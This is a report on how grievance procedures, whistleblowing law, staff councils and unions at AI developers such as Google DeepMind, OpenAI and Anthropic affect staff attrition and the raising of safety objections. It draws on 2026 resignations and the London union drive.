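# Grievance procedures, staff councils and unions at AI developers, and their effect on staff turnover and safety objections

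## The kinds of staff representation and the terms used

Employees who disagree with their employer can raise the matter alone, raise it with colleagues, or leave. For those who stay, companies, unions and legislatures have created formal arrangements, from hotlines run by the employer to unions that negotiate for a whole group of jobs. Supporters of such arrangements at AI developers hope that fewer staff will resign and that senior managers will hear sooner when staff think a system is dangerous. The arrangements are old, and most were designed with pay, hours and unfair discipline in mind.

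Suppose a researcher who tests new models at an AI developer thinks the tests have missed a dangerous capability in one of them, and that its release, planned for three weeks' time, should wait. Her manager has heard her out and disagrees. She has a safety objection, which means a staff member's claim that a system, test, release or contract creates an unacceptable risk to people outside the company. She can drop it, resign, or take it further by one of six routes, though her employer may well offer only one or two of them.

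| Route | Who receives the objection | Who decides | What the employer must do | What protects the researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run channel | An office or hotline that the company controls | Management | Follow its own policy; British law sets no duty to act | Company policy; whistleblowing law if her report qualifies |
| Grievance procedure with internal appeal | A manager, then a different manager | Management | Hold a meeting, give a decision, hear an appeal | A companion at the meeting; whistleblowing law if her report qualifies |
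| Grievance procedure with outside arbitration | Managers, then an arbitrator | The arbitrator, within the terms of the agreement | Obey the ruling | The agreement, which often bars dismissal without just cause |
| Staff council | Employee representatives, who take it to management | Management | Inform or consult, as far as statute or agreement requires | Mainly that a representative can speak for her |
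| Recognised union | Union representatives | Both sides on subjects open to bargaining; management on the rest | Bargain over those subjects | The collective agreement; laws against anti-union retaliation |
| Informal concerted activity | Whomever the group addresses | Management | Nothing | US labour law, if the subject counts as working conditions |

### How each route would handle her objection

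A company-run channel is a hotline, form or office that the employer sets up and controls. A researcher files a report, someone in the legal department or on a safety committee reads it, and the company decides whether to investigate. British employers have no legal duty to keep a whistleblowing policy or act on a report, though the UK government recommends both (*Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, 2026). If her report of wrongdoing or danger counts as a "protected disclosure" under British law, the company may not dismiss her or treat her worse for making it, and a confidentiality agreement cannot remove this protection. A tribunal can award uncapped compensation, and she can apply to keep her salary until the final hearing. The company can still follow all these rules without addressing her objection, and release the model on schedule.

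The protection covers agency workers, but probably not a self-employed specialist whom the company hires to test the model by attacking it. The United States has no single equivalent, so a worker's claim there would depend on her state and the subject of her report.

A grievance procedure sets out in writing how an employee can dispute a decision, with deadlines, appeals and sometimes an outside arbitrator. Acas, Britain's public conciliation service for workplace disputes, publishes the standard model, the *Code of Practice on Disciplinary and Grievance Procedures* (2015). Under the Code, the employer should establish the facts, hold a meeting without unreasonable delay, let the employee bring a colleague or union representative, and allow an appeal. The UK government's page *Handling an employee's grievance* adds that the written procedure should set a time limit for each stage and name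 another contact in case the usual one is involved in the dispute. The Code does not bind employers directly, but a tribunal can raise an award by up to 25 per cent if the employer unreasonably ignored it, or cut the award if the employee did.

The researcher therefore gets a hearing, a deadline and an appeal, which is more than a hotline guarantees, but a manager still makes the final decision. The Code does not require a company to delay a release while an appeal is open, and three weeks is a short time for a meeting, an investigation and an appeal.

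In outside arbitration, a neutral person accepted by both sides hears the dispute after the internal stages fail and issues a binding ruling. American union contracts commonly include this stage, and some non-union employers offer a version of it. The arbitrator rules on whether the employer broke the agreement, so a claim that a model is dangerous gives no basis for a ruling unless the agreement contains a term about testing or release. Arbitration could help the researcher if the company punishes her, for instance for refusing to sign off the tests. The arbitrator could then order the company to take her back, but this would not undo the model's release.

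A staff council is a body of employee representatives whom management informs or consults but who do not bargain as a union. It is usually called a works council where statute gives it rights. In a consultation, management explains a plan, hears the reply and then makes its own decision. Councils appeal to researchers mostly for practical reasons, since a representative can raise a researcher's objection without naming the researcher, and a council that sees plans early may learn about a release before everyone considers the date settled.

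A recognised union goes further, because the employer has agreed, or been ordered by a public authority, to bargain with it on behalf of a bargaining unit, the group of jobs the union represents. Some staff at Google DeepMind in London have sought recognition. Bargaining gives employees leverage, and a union could in principle ask for a release-review clause that an arbitrator would enforce. But the employer's duty to bargain centres on pay, hours and conditions, so management could refuse to discuss release dates.

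Concerted activity is the US legal term for employees acting together over working conditions, with or without a union. For example, a researcher and thirty colleagues might write directly to the chief executive about a model's safety, without going through a grievance procedure, staff council or union. The company does not have to answer, so their influence depends on how many of them sign and how badly the company needs them. Whether US law protects the letter depends on whether a dispute about a model's safety is also a dispute about their working conditions.

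### Grievances and safety objections

Most of these routes handle a complaint about the complainant's own treatment more easily than a warning about harm to strangers. Scotland's Independent National Whistleblowing Officer, who reviews how the health service there handles concerns, says in *The difference between a grievance and a concern* that whistleblowing has to involve the public interest, while a grievance relates solely to an individual, such as one about pay, workplace rules, unfair treatment or a quarrel with a colleague. British law makes the same distinction, and Acas' *What someone can whistleblow about* confirms that whistleblowing protection does not cover a purely personal problem.

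The researcher's objection should pass the public-interest test fairly easily. According to the *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, a tribunal may consider how many people the wrongdoing affects, how serious it is, whether it was deliberate and who is responsible. A widely used model affects many people, which helps her case. Her concern must also fit one of the listed kinds of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety, and she must reasonably believe that it has happened, is happening or is likely to happen. That belief could be hard to show if, for example, she puts the chance of serious harm at one in fifty. She can argue that the danger is present even if the harm is improbable, but a company lawyer would surely press her on the word "likely".

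In practice the two kinds of complaint are hard to separate. If the researcher objects and her manager then drops her from the release review, she has a grievance about her treatment as well as a safety objection about the model. The British charity Protect, which advises whistleblowers, calls the boundary "a really tricky distinction", and the legal definitions overlap. Under the Code, any concern, problem or complaint that an employee raises with an employer is a grievance. In a case over a disclosure from July 2017, the Employment Appeal Tribunal accepted that a protected disclosure was also a grievance in that sense, so the award could be higher if the employer had ignored the Code. Acas nonetheless suggests separate procedures. Its *Responding to a disclosure* advises an employer who receives a grievance that may contain a disclosure to check with the person who raised it, and says the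 employer may have to run both procedures side by side. If the employee used the wrong form, the employer should confirm in writing that the whistleblowing procedure has replaced the grievance procedure.

The distinction between grievances and safety objections matters because they call for different remedies and different expertise. A company can settle a grievance by giving the complainant an apology, a transfer or a different manager, but moving a researcher who raised a safety objection to another team doesn't change the model. A personnel officer can find out whether a manager bullied someone, but will struggle to judge whether a test of a model's abilities was adequate. An AI developer that sends safety objections through its ordinary grievance procedure will probably treat them fairly but answer them without the necessary expertise.

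British practice is moving further towards informal settlement. Acas' *Draft Code of Practice on disciplinary and grievance procedures* (2026) puts early, informal resolution into the Code itself, which tribunals must take into account. Acas estimates that formal disciplinary and grievance procedures cost British employers £2.36 billion a year, and that informal resolution costs a tenth as much. The law firm HSF Kramer expects the new Code to take effect in 2027 and points out that tribunals could then adjust an award if either side unreasonably failed to try informal resolution. This approach is sensible for disputes over treatment, but it carries a risk for safety objections because the draft makes written confirmation of an informal outcome optional. An informal conversation may leave no record that anyone warned the company, which is one more reason to handle safety objections in a separate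 procedure.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The terms "exit" and "voice" used in this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which asks what customers and members do when a firm or organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or try to change things from inside (voice). Economists had mostly studied exit, and political scientists voice. Hirschman examined how each affects the other and reached two conclusions that seem to conflict.

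Hirschman argued that voice (complaining) weakens when exit (leaving) is easy. His starting case was the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service even though lorries competed with it for long-distance freight. He argued that this competition made improvement less likely, because the shippers who cared most about good service moved to the roads, and the railway, which could count on public money, lost the customers who would have complained the loudest. Similarly, if the staff who worry most about safety are the first to resign from an AI developer, the next risky release meets less resistance inside the company than the last one did.

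Yet a credible threat of exit strengthens voice. Managers have more reason to listen to a researcher who could leave than to one who cannot, and she need not state the threat if everybody understands it. Its strength depends on her outside option, the best alternative she would have if she left, including the pay and the work itself.

The two claims are compatible because being able to leave is different from leaving. The threat to leave works only while the person is still there. On this account, objections should count for most at a company where good people could easily leave but mostly stay. Hirschman used loyalty to explain why anyone in that position would stay. Loyal members put off leaving in the hope that they or somebody else can put things right, and the delay gives voice time to work. But if members are so loyal that management is certain they will never leave, the threat has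 no effect.

In his book, Hirschman treated exit as generally having no downside unless loyalty held people back, and voice as taking time and effort, a comparison that favours leaving. His later article *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980) describes situations in which he had underrated voice, including those where the effort of speaking up becomes a benefit because people value taking part. Employees can also lose more by leaving than railway customers do. They may have to give up shares that have not yet vested, or accept a non-disparagement clause, a contract term that forbids criticising the employer, sometimes after employment ends. Richard Freeman and James Medoff later built a theory of unions on Hirschman's scheme, with the union as the employees' voice.

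### Fewer quits and earlier objections

This report treats the effect of staff representation on quits separately from its effect on how early staff raise safety objections, because an arrangement that improves one may not improve the other. Quits are departures that the employee chooses, as distinct from dismissals and layoffs. Attrition is the broader figure, the share of staff who leave in a year for any reason. A safety objection is early if it reaches someone with authority over the decision while the decision is still easy to change. That means before the company announces a release date, and certainly before customers have the model.

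A channel for staff objections can reduce resignations without improving safety. Hirschman illustrated this danger with former official James Thomson's account of how Lyndon Johnson's administration treated internal doubters about the Vietnam War. Colleagues gave the dissenter a recognised role and a regular hearing. He felt he had done his duty and they felt they had considered the other side, but the war continued. Because they knew what he would say, they could discount it in advance. An AI developer could unintentionally do the same with a well-run safety inbox. A researcher who reports a concern and receives a courteous reply might feel heard and stay, without the report changing the release date.

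A researcher who resigns and publicly explains why adds one to the attrition count, but she may also put her objection in front of the board, a regulator and the press within a day. Hirschman saw that leaving does not always end a person's stake in the outcome. Parents who move their children to private schools still live in a country affected by the quality of its public schools, and a researcher who resigns still lives in the world where the company releases its model. For such people, he thought, the choice is between voice from within and voice from outside. A researcher who has left no longer sees the test results, so she can object to this release but will know much less about the next one.

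A formal grievance procedure can change when staff raise objections, even if nobody leaves. It may persuade a nervous junior employee to speak in the first week instead of never, but it may also lead a confident senior employee, who would have gone straight to the chief executive, to file a form and wait for the appeal.

Quits are also much easier to count than safety objections, because they appear in payroll records and, within weeks, on public career profiles. Objections mostly stay in confidential files. A rise in their number is also hard to interpret, since it could mean that the company's systems have become more dangerous or that staff have come to trust the process for raising objections.

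## How many staff leave AI developers, and why

### The available figures

Most public figures on departures from AI developers come from outside firms that track staff careers using public information. The newest are from Zeki Data, a British company that in August 2026 tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind hired about two such people for every one who left in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about twelve in the second quarter of 2023. In 2025, Meta hired 3 for every one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Anthropic 22.

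These ratios depend on hiring as well as departures, so they do not measure attrition. If two companies with 1,000 researchers each lost 150 in a year, their attrition would be the same. But if one hired 300 people that year and the other hired 1,500, their ratios would be two and ten.

Zeki's growth figures can be used to convert its hiring ratios into rough departure rates. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97 per cent a year. With 5.7 hires for each departure, the company gains 4.7 people for each one who leaves. If it grew by 97 per cent in 2025, departures would have equalled about 21 per cent of the staff at the start of the year, or 14 per cent of the average headcount during it. The same calculation for Anthropic, which has grown by 152 per cent a year, gives about 7 and 4 per cent. Growth in 2025 may have differed from the average, so both estimates could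 be off by several percentage points. Zeki leaves out managers and non-technical staff, and its ratios don't separate quits from dismissals.

The best-known retention figures are older and come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm. It used LinkedIn profiles to calculate the share of new employees still at each company two years after joining. The last column below converts those shares into yearly departure rates, assuming the rate was constant.

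| Developer | Hires per departure, technical staff (Zeki, from Nolan) | Still there after two years, all staff (SignalFire) | Implied departures per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% | 12% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 80% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | 64% (whole company) | 20% |
| xAI | No figure | No figure | No figure |

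SignalFire's percentages describe an earlier labour market. The Anthropic employees in its sample joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so many of them decided whether to stay before the most intense bidding for researchers began. The sample also mixes researchers with salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, and counts layoffs and quits together. Counting them together matters less at DeepMind, which has had no layoffs in years, according to Steinhorn (2026) in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*.

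In a passage on the largest technology companies, SignalFire (2026) put attrition among engineers at about 9 per cent, but it published no new retention table for AI developers. The Pragmatic Engineer, an industry newsletter, was still using the older retention figure of 67 per cent for OpenAI in 2026.

xAI is missing from SignalFire's table because it had not existed for the whole period. The nearest substitute is a count by TensorFeed (2026), which found that none of xAI's 11 co-founders remained by April 2026. Founders are too few and too unusual to represent the rest of the staff.

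Author lists on well-known papers have a similar weakness, but they at least cover researchers. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures, named 29 authors, 13 of whom have since left. That is about 11 per cent a year over five years, close to the rate that SignalFire's figure implies for DeepMind as a whole. Meta's 2023 paper on the Llama language model named 14 authors, of whom the company kept only three.

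### What pulls staff away and what keeps them

Most researchers and engineers who leave DeepMind continue building AI elsewhere. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25 per cent went to Anthropic, 21 per cent to Meta and 14 per cent to OpenAI. Five current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons for the latest departures: cash-heavy offers, the chance of shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public, frustration at Google's position in the AI race, and poor morale.

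Employers retain staff largely by granting shares that vest, which means the company promises the shares at the start and hands them over in instalments. If a researcher has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years and she leaves after one year, she loses $3 million unless her next employer replaces it, which a rich rival can easily do.

OpenAI has sped up vesting for new employees and paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Meta have also offered researchers large share packages with accelerated vesting. Faster vesting helps a company recruit, but it makes staff harder to keep later, because a dissatisfied researcher whose shares have all vested gives up much less by resigning.

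Staff at a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale or goes public. OpenAI had filed confidentially for a public offering by June 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 in *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026). Some researchers want equity in OpenAI or Anthropic before any listing, Axios reported in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). A planned offering therefore attracts recruits and gives existing staff a reason to stay until they can sell. That reason then disappears, and those who have made the most money can best afford to resign on principle. A developer that set up a grievance procedure in the year of its listing would find it very hard to tell whether the procedure or the listing had changed its attrition.

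Pay does not fully explain why staff stay or leave. According to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached, and he said staff were staying anyway. SignalFire attributes Anthropic's retention to autonomy and open debate, but it did not test the simpler explanation that Anthropic's shares were becoming more valuable. Fortune (2025) noted that some employers also rely on strict non-compete clauses, which limit where staff can work after they leave.

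Researchers told Axios that they also care about computing power, influence over what gets built and freedom to follow their own technical approach. Some fear that AI will soon automate their work and want to use their bargaining power while they have it. Start-ups offer money and control. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left to found a company that raised $1.1 billion in its first round. But start-ups lose people too. Lilian Weng was the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year.

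Some of these motives involve complaints that a staff council could plausibly take up. In 2025 DeepMind tightened its review of research papers and put a six-month embargo on some of them. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products for Google. A council could press for looser publication rules, which might persuade a researcher who cares about publishing to stay, but it could do little about a rival's offer of several million dollars.

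Some staff leave because they want their company to be less cautious. Noam Shazeer quit Google in 2021 because it would not release a chatbot he had helped build. Google paid about $2.7 billion to bring him back, but he left again in June 2026, for OpenAI. A developer that listened more closely to researchers like Shazeer might keep more of them and release its systems sooner.

### Public resignations over safety and military work

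In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". About 600 employees had signed a letter asking the company to refuse such work, and more than 20 directors and vice-presidents signed it openly, IBTimes UK reported in *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. At least four of the staff who have since resigned gave Google's military work as a reason.

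Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, tried most of the routes open to a single employee. In early 2026, he first objected to Google's sales of cloud services to US immigration enforcement by emailing the heads of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud. According to his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), none of them replied. As the Pentagon deal approached, he drafted a 25-page counterproposal with contract terms and oversight arrangements.

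Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that DeepMind's then chief executive, Demis Hassabis, passed the proposal to senior policy staff. Junior colleagues reviewed it, but the senior staff never got back to him, and Google signed the deal a few weeks later. On his account, the objection reached the chief executive before the company had committed itself, but nobody had a duty to answer it.

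During maternity leave, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, considered not returning to her job, but went back after a departing colleague put her in touch with staff who were organising a union. She organised for another year and resigned in October 2026, having decided that petitions were not enough, according to HR NEWS in *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. Her delay fits Hirschman's account of loyalty. It is one case, but it bears directly on whether organising keeps people in their jobs.

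Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who had criticised the deal in the press in April, also left in October. He said Google's oversight of military uses was not "sufficient or meaningful enough", according to the Financial Express. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles, has dedicated channels for employees' concerns and forbids retaliation. *A Google Director Quit Over the Company's Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) reports that René Mayrhofer, a Google director outside DeepMind, complained that top management had decided such matters without debate.

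Other researchers left over the risks of advanced AI. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, resigned in September and wrote in The Atlantic that the company was not taking enough care (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*).

Three safety researchers who left in August and September had wider complaints. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Joe Benton argues that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety. He and Josh Engels, who was at DeepMind, both chose to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of AI systems. Engels said he had enjoyed his job and had turned down Anthropic and OpenAI, according to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), which also covers the resignation of his colleague Bilal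 Chughtai. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*, set off the September wave of publicity.

Tech Brew (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, and Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, left in February.

| Person and employer | Left or announced, 2026 | Stated reason | Objected internally first? | Source |
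|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February | General: pressure "to set aside what matters most" | Unclear | Tech Brew |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February | Adverts in ChatGPT, given what users confide to it | Unclear | Tech Brew |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | June | Pentagon contract | Yes: emails, internal posts and a draft contract | Turner |
| René Mayrhofer, Google | Summer | Pentagon contract | Unclear; he said staff had no debate to join | *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* |
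| Josh Engels, Google DeepMind | August | Risk of serious harm from self-improving AI | Unclear; he had enjoyed the job | DNA India |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | August | Industry race; wanted to inform the public from outside | Unclear | Benton |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic | September | Risk of human extinction | Unclear | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| Bilal Chughtai, Google DeepMind | September | AI advancing faster than safety research | Unclear | DNA India |
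| David Robinson, OpenAI | September | Too little care between launches | Unclear | The Indian Express |
| Andreas Kirsch, Google DeepMind | October | Weak oversight of military uses | Criticised the deal publicly in April | Financial Express |
| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind | October | Work with the US and Israeli militaries | Yes: union organising, a demonstration and a personal sick-out | HR NEWS |

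The military objectors wanted Google to refuse or rewrite particular contracts, which its managers could do. Benton, Engels and Chughtai objected to the pace of the whole industry, and no appeal panel at Anthropic or DeepMind could have ordered OpenAI to slow down. Better internal channels might have kept Turner or Kirsch, and perhaps Robinson, who criticised how his own employer worked. Such channels probably would not have kept Engels, who liked his job and left to do different work.

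Nobody can calculate a rate from these eleven names. If 15 per cent of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data left in a year, about 3,100 people would have gone, almost all without a public explanation. Some of them may have had safety objections. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation and damage to their careers, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*, and a non-disparagement clause can keep a leaver quiet. Mayrhofer said that he had a tenured academic post to rely on and that many colleagues had no such security, AskFuzz reported. The people who speak out are therefore likely to be those who risk least by doing so.

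Stated reasons are also unreliable. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons, and Turner had urged him to use his influence against the Pentagon deal. When Dean left in August, he said he wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked it to the deal. A researcher counting resignations over military work would have to guess whether to include Dean's.

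Public cases also leave out people who objected and stayed, who may well include most of the 600 who signed the letter. Some departures over safety disputes are dismissals. Geo News (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October for mishandling sensitive information, and their departures count toward its attrition just as Robinson's does.

### How much attrition better channels could prevent

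A hypothetical developer employs 1,000 researchers and loses 150 in a year, an attrition rate of 15 per cent, which is within the range that SignalFire's figures imply. If 15 of the 150 left over objections that the company did not meet, and a new grievance procedure or union halved that number, attrition would fall to 14.25 per cent.

Chance alone would usually move the rate by more than that. If each of 1,000 researchers independently has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in a year, the sampling error of the yearly rate is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.1 percentage points. The error of the difference between the years before and after the change is larger, about 1.6 points, because both rates vary.

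The new procedure should reduce turnover more in a safety team, where more people leave over objections. If 30 people leave a team of 100 in a year, 12 of them over unmet objections, and the procedure halves that 12, total departures would fall from 30 to 24.

| | All researchers | Safety team |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 | 100 |
| Leavers in a year | 150 | 30 |
| Leavers over unmet objections | 15 | 12 |
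| Attrition before and after halving these | 15% and 14.25% | 30% and 24% |
| Fall in attrition | 0.75 points | 6 points |
| Sampling error of one year's rate | 1.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Sampling error of the difference between two years | 1.6 points | 6.3 points |
| Staff needed in each year for the fall to equal two such errors | About 18,000 | About 440 |

The safety team's 6-point fall is larger than the standard error of a single year's rate but slightly smaller than that of the difference between two years, which is the relevant error for a comparison. Statisticians usually treat a change as real only if it is at least about two standard errors. To reach that threshold, the developer would need about 440 safety staff in each year, more than four times the size of its team. For researchers in general, it would need about 18,000, which is about as many people as Zeki could find at ten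 companies.

In practice the uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes that people decide independently, and they often don't. When the Nobel laureate John Jumper left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. Fortune (2024) listed eight departures from OpenAI after Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the joint heads of a safety team there, resigned that May. One popular leader's decision could hide the effect of a new grievance procedure or be mistaken for it.

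A benefit may be worth having even if it is too small to detect in attrition figures. Keeping six experienced people in a team of 100 could make a real difference to its work, and any replacements would need time to learn the systems.

A developer would learn more by counting departures over objections than by measuring total attrition. Among the 1,000 researchers, a fall from 15 such departures to seven or eight would be about one and a half times its sampling error, but only half the sampling error if total attrition were measured. The count depends on leavers giving their real reasons, which they are more likely to do if someone outside management asks them and nothing they say can affect their shares.

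## The case for organising staff

Two days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group for people who shared his worries but still had their jobs. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that it began as a side project to create "stronger safeguards" and help employees hold a company to its safety commitments. Mishkin suggested that staff who stayed ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

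That November, *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, by the Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander, made the fullest argument for staying and organising. *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, had made a similar case in May, when Google DeepMind staff in London first asked the company to recognise a union. Alexander writes mainly for people who fear that AI will escape human control, while the DeepMind organisers object mainly to military use of Google's models, but they agree on why staff have power and should use it soon.

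### Why organisers think staff have power

The argument starts from how few people can do this work. In most strikes the employer could find replacements, so unions rely heavily on laws that restrict dismissal. Alexander thinks good AI researchers hardly need those laws, because each is worth tens of millions of dollars and is nearly irreplaceable. He argues that if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out together, the company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, uses the same reasoning and describes the loss of staff as potentially fatal for an AI developer, much more so than for other technology companies. Steinhorn adds that new recruits may be nearly impossible to train, since a new model can replace the one they are learning before they finish.

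Recent departures give this some support. Nolan (2026), in *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, lists a talent exodus among the troubles surrounding Demis Hassabis's exit as chief executive in August. But DeepMind has kept operating while losing about one researcher for every two it hires. The dozen people in Alexander's example are also far fewer than the thousand or so a DeepMind union would represent. A company might give in to a few lead researchers within days but wait for everyone else to give up.

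Acting together should also make each person harder to punish. A manager can sideline one researcher who keeps objecting without her colleagues learning why, but sidelining forty people who have signed the same demand is much harder to hide. Alexander points out that US law would also forbid a company from dismissing people for belonging to a staff organisation or planning demands together.

Acting together has not always protected staff, though. Lovely acknowledges that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. He does not say how many of them did work that was hard to replace, which is what counts, according to Alexander. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin, who belongs to the technology branch of the Communication Workers Union (CWU), has brought a legal claim that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against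 its work for Israel. Google disputes the claim, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*.

The organisers also want somebody inside the company to check that it keeps its promises, and DeepMind's history shows why. Lovely writes that when the founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they turned down twice as much money from Facebook, which had refused to guarantee an independent ethics board. Google agreed to the board and to a clause that kept DeepMind's technology away from militaries. The board met once, in 2015. Two years later the founders tried to break away from Google, but they stayed after it raised pay and share awards for them and their staff. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons.

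Alexander argues that a staff organisation would help even at a company whose leaders are sincere. Executives struggle to make believable promises because nobody inside the company can enforce them. If staff could investigate a broken promise and protest, outsiders would have more reason to believe the next one. He suggests that staff demand independent evaluators with the same access as employees by a fixed date, and figures on how the company divides its computing power and how fast it is automating its own research.

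A fixed date would help, because staff can check whether the company has met it. But the DeepMind story is weaker evidence for a union than it first appears. The founders had a signed contract, direct access to Google's leadership and enough standing to threaten to leave, and they still failed to get a second meeting of the board. A union would have more members and would keep pressing after any one founder gave up, but it would still need a way to make Google act on a breach.

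Organisers also think they have limited time. AI researchers are trying to automate their own work, Lovely observes, and if they succeed they will lose their leverage before everyone else does. Alexander thinks this could start as soon as 2027. DeepMind employees told Steinhorn that they want a union in place before companies can claim that software will replace researchers too. If they are right about the timing, workers who need two years to win union recognition may have lost their bargaining power by then. They would need to secure something lasting, such as a contract term or a law, before they lose it.

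Organising may also give unhappy staff a reason to stay. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) describes a Meta employee in London who was disheartened by layoffs and by software that recorded staff's keystrokes to train AI. The employee said the choice was to quit or do something about it, chose to organise, and changed their display name on internal platforms to "Union Rep". Sofia Liguori returned to DeepMind for the same reason and stayed for another year. These cases show that organising keeps some people in their jobs, but not how common this is. Liguori's case also suggests that the effect can wear off if the organising achieves nothing.

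### An informal association or a recognised union

Alexander recommends that AI staff organise through informal concerted activity, which in US law needs only two employees acting together. Despite his title, he neither wants nor expects them to seek official recognition. They could put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union", or call themselves a research council if "union" sounds too hostile. The DeepMind organisers want official recognition, with a ballot, a bargaining unit and an employer that must negotiate.

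| | Informal association | Recognised union |
|---|---|---|
| What it takes to start | Two employees | Enough support for a ballot, then a majority of votes; or the employer's consent |
| Whom it speaks for | Those who join | Everyone in the bargaining unit, including those who voted no |
| What the employer must do | Refrain from punishing protected activity | Bargain in good faith, without having to agree |
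| What it can raise | Anything, though legal protection covers only working conditions | Mainly working conditions, under closer legal scrutiny |
| Main source of pressure | Members whom the company cannot easily replace | The duty to bargain, plus the threat of a strike |
| Main weakness | The company can decline to meet it | It takes time, and the employer can contest its scope |

Alexander is writing about American law, but the DeepMind drive is British, so a London researcher who copied his plan could not assume she had the same protection.

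On his account, a developer could not lawfully fire staff for striking over working conditions, but it could hire replacements during the strike and then tell the strikers that their jobs had been filled. It could lawfully fire staff who struck over a safety issue unconnected to their own work. He thinks these legal gaps matter little, since a company that cannot replace its researchers gains nothing by firing them. He also thinks many safety demands, such as whistleblower protection and staffing for safety teams, count as workplace demands.

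This reasoning suits famous researchers better than junior ones. The researcher who wants to delay a release that is three weeks away might be one of the few people who understand how the model works. An informal group that includes her could then get a meeting with the chief executive that week. But if she joined last year and runs standard tests, the company could probably manage without her, and she would need the legal protection that Alexander treats as secondary. A recognised union would give her more security, but only if it already existed, because no union could go from first meeting to recognition in three weeks.

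The informal route therefore looks better for raising an urgent objection, at least where senior people join. Union recognition is more useful to someone deciding whether to stay for several years, because an agreement continues after the people who negotiated it have left.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff began organising in February 2025, when Google dropped the weapons pledge, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The drive became public in May 2026, shortly after Google's deal with the Pentagon.

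In a ballot of CWU members at DeepMind, 98 per cent backed a request for union recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Many accounts, including Lovely's, said that DeepMind's British staff had voted to unionise, but Fortune (2026) noted that nobody had polled the staff in general. People who have already joined a union are likely to want their employer to recognise it, so the result is weak evidence of their colleagues' views.

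The CWU and a second union, Unite, then wrote to Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, asking for joint recognition on behalf of at least 1,000 staff tied to the London office. They gave the company ten working days to reply. The staff behind the request had four main demands, which Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* sets out:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military;
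- the return of the pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms;
- an independent ethics body;
- a right for each employee to refuse work on moral grounds.

The right to refuse would probably do most to keep people in their jobs. An engineer who can decline a military project has less reason to resign over it, though the project still goes ahead if a colleague takes her place. Refusals could also alert managers to an objection before the company has built anything, for example if eight of the ten people assigned to a project turn it down. An ethics body could hear objections early too, if it met more often than DeepMind's last one and saw contracts before Google signed them.

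None of these demands appeared in the formal request. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that the unions asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be out of scope. Employees told Steinhorn that Google has since taken the legal position that they may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. What the union could achieve depends largely on whether British law sets the same limit.

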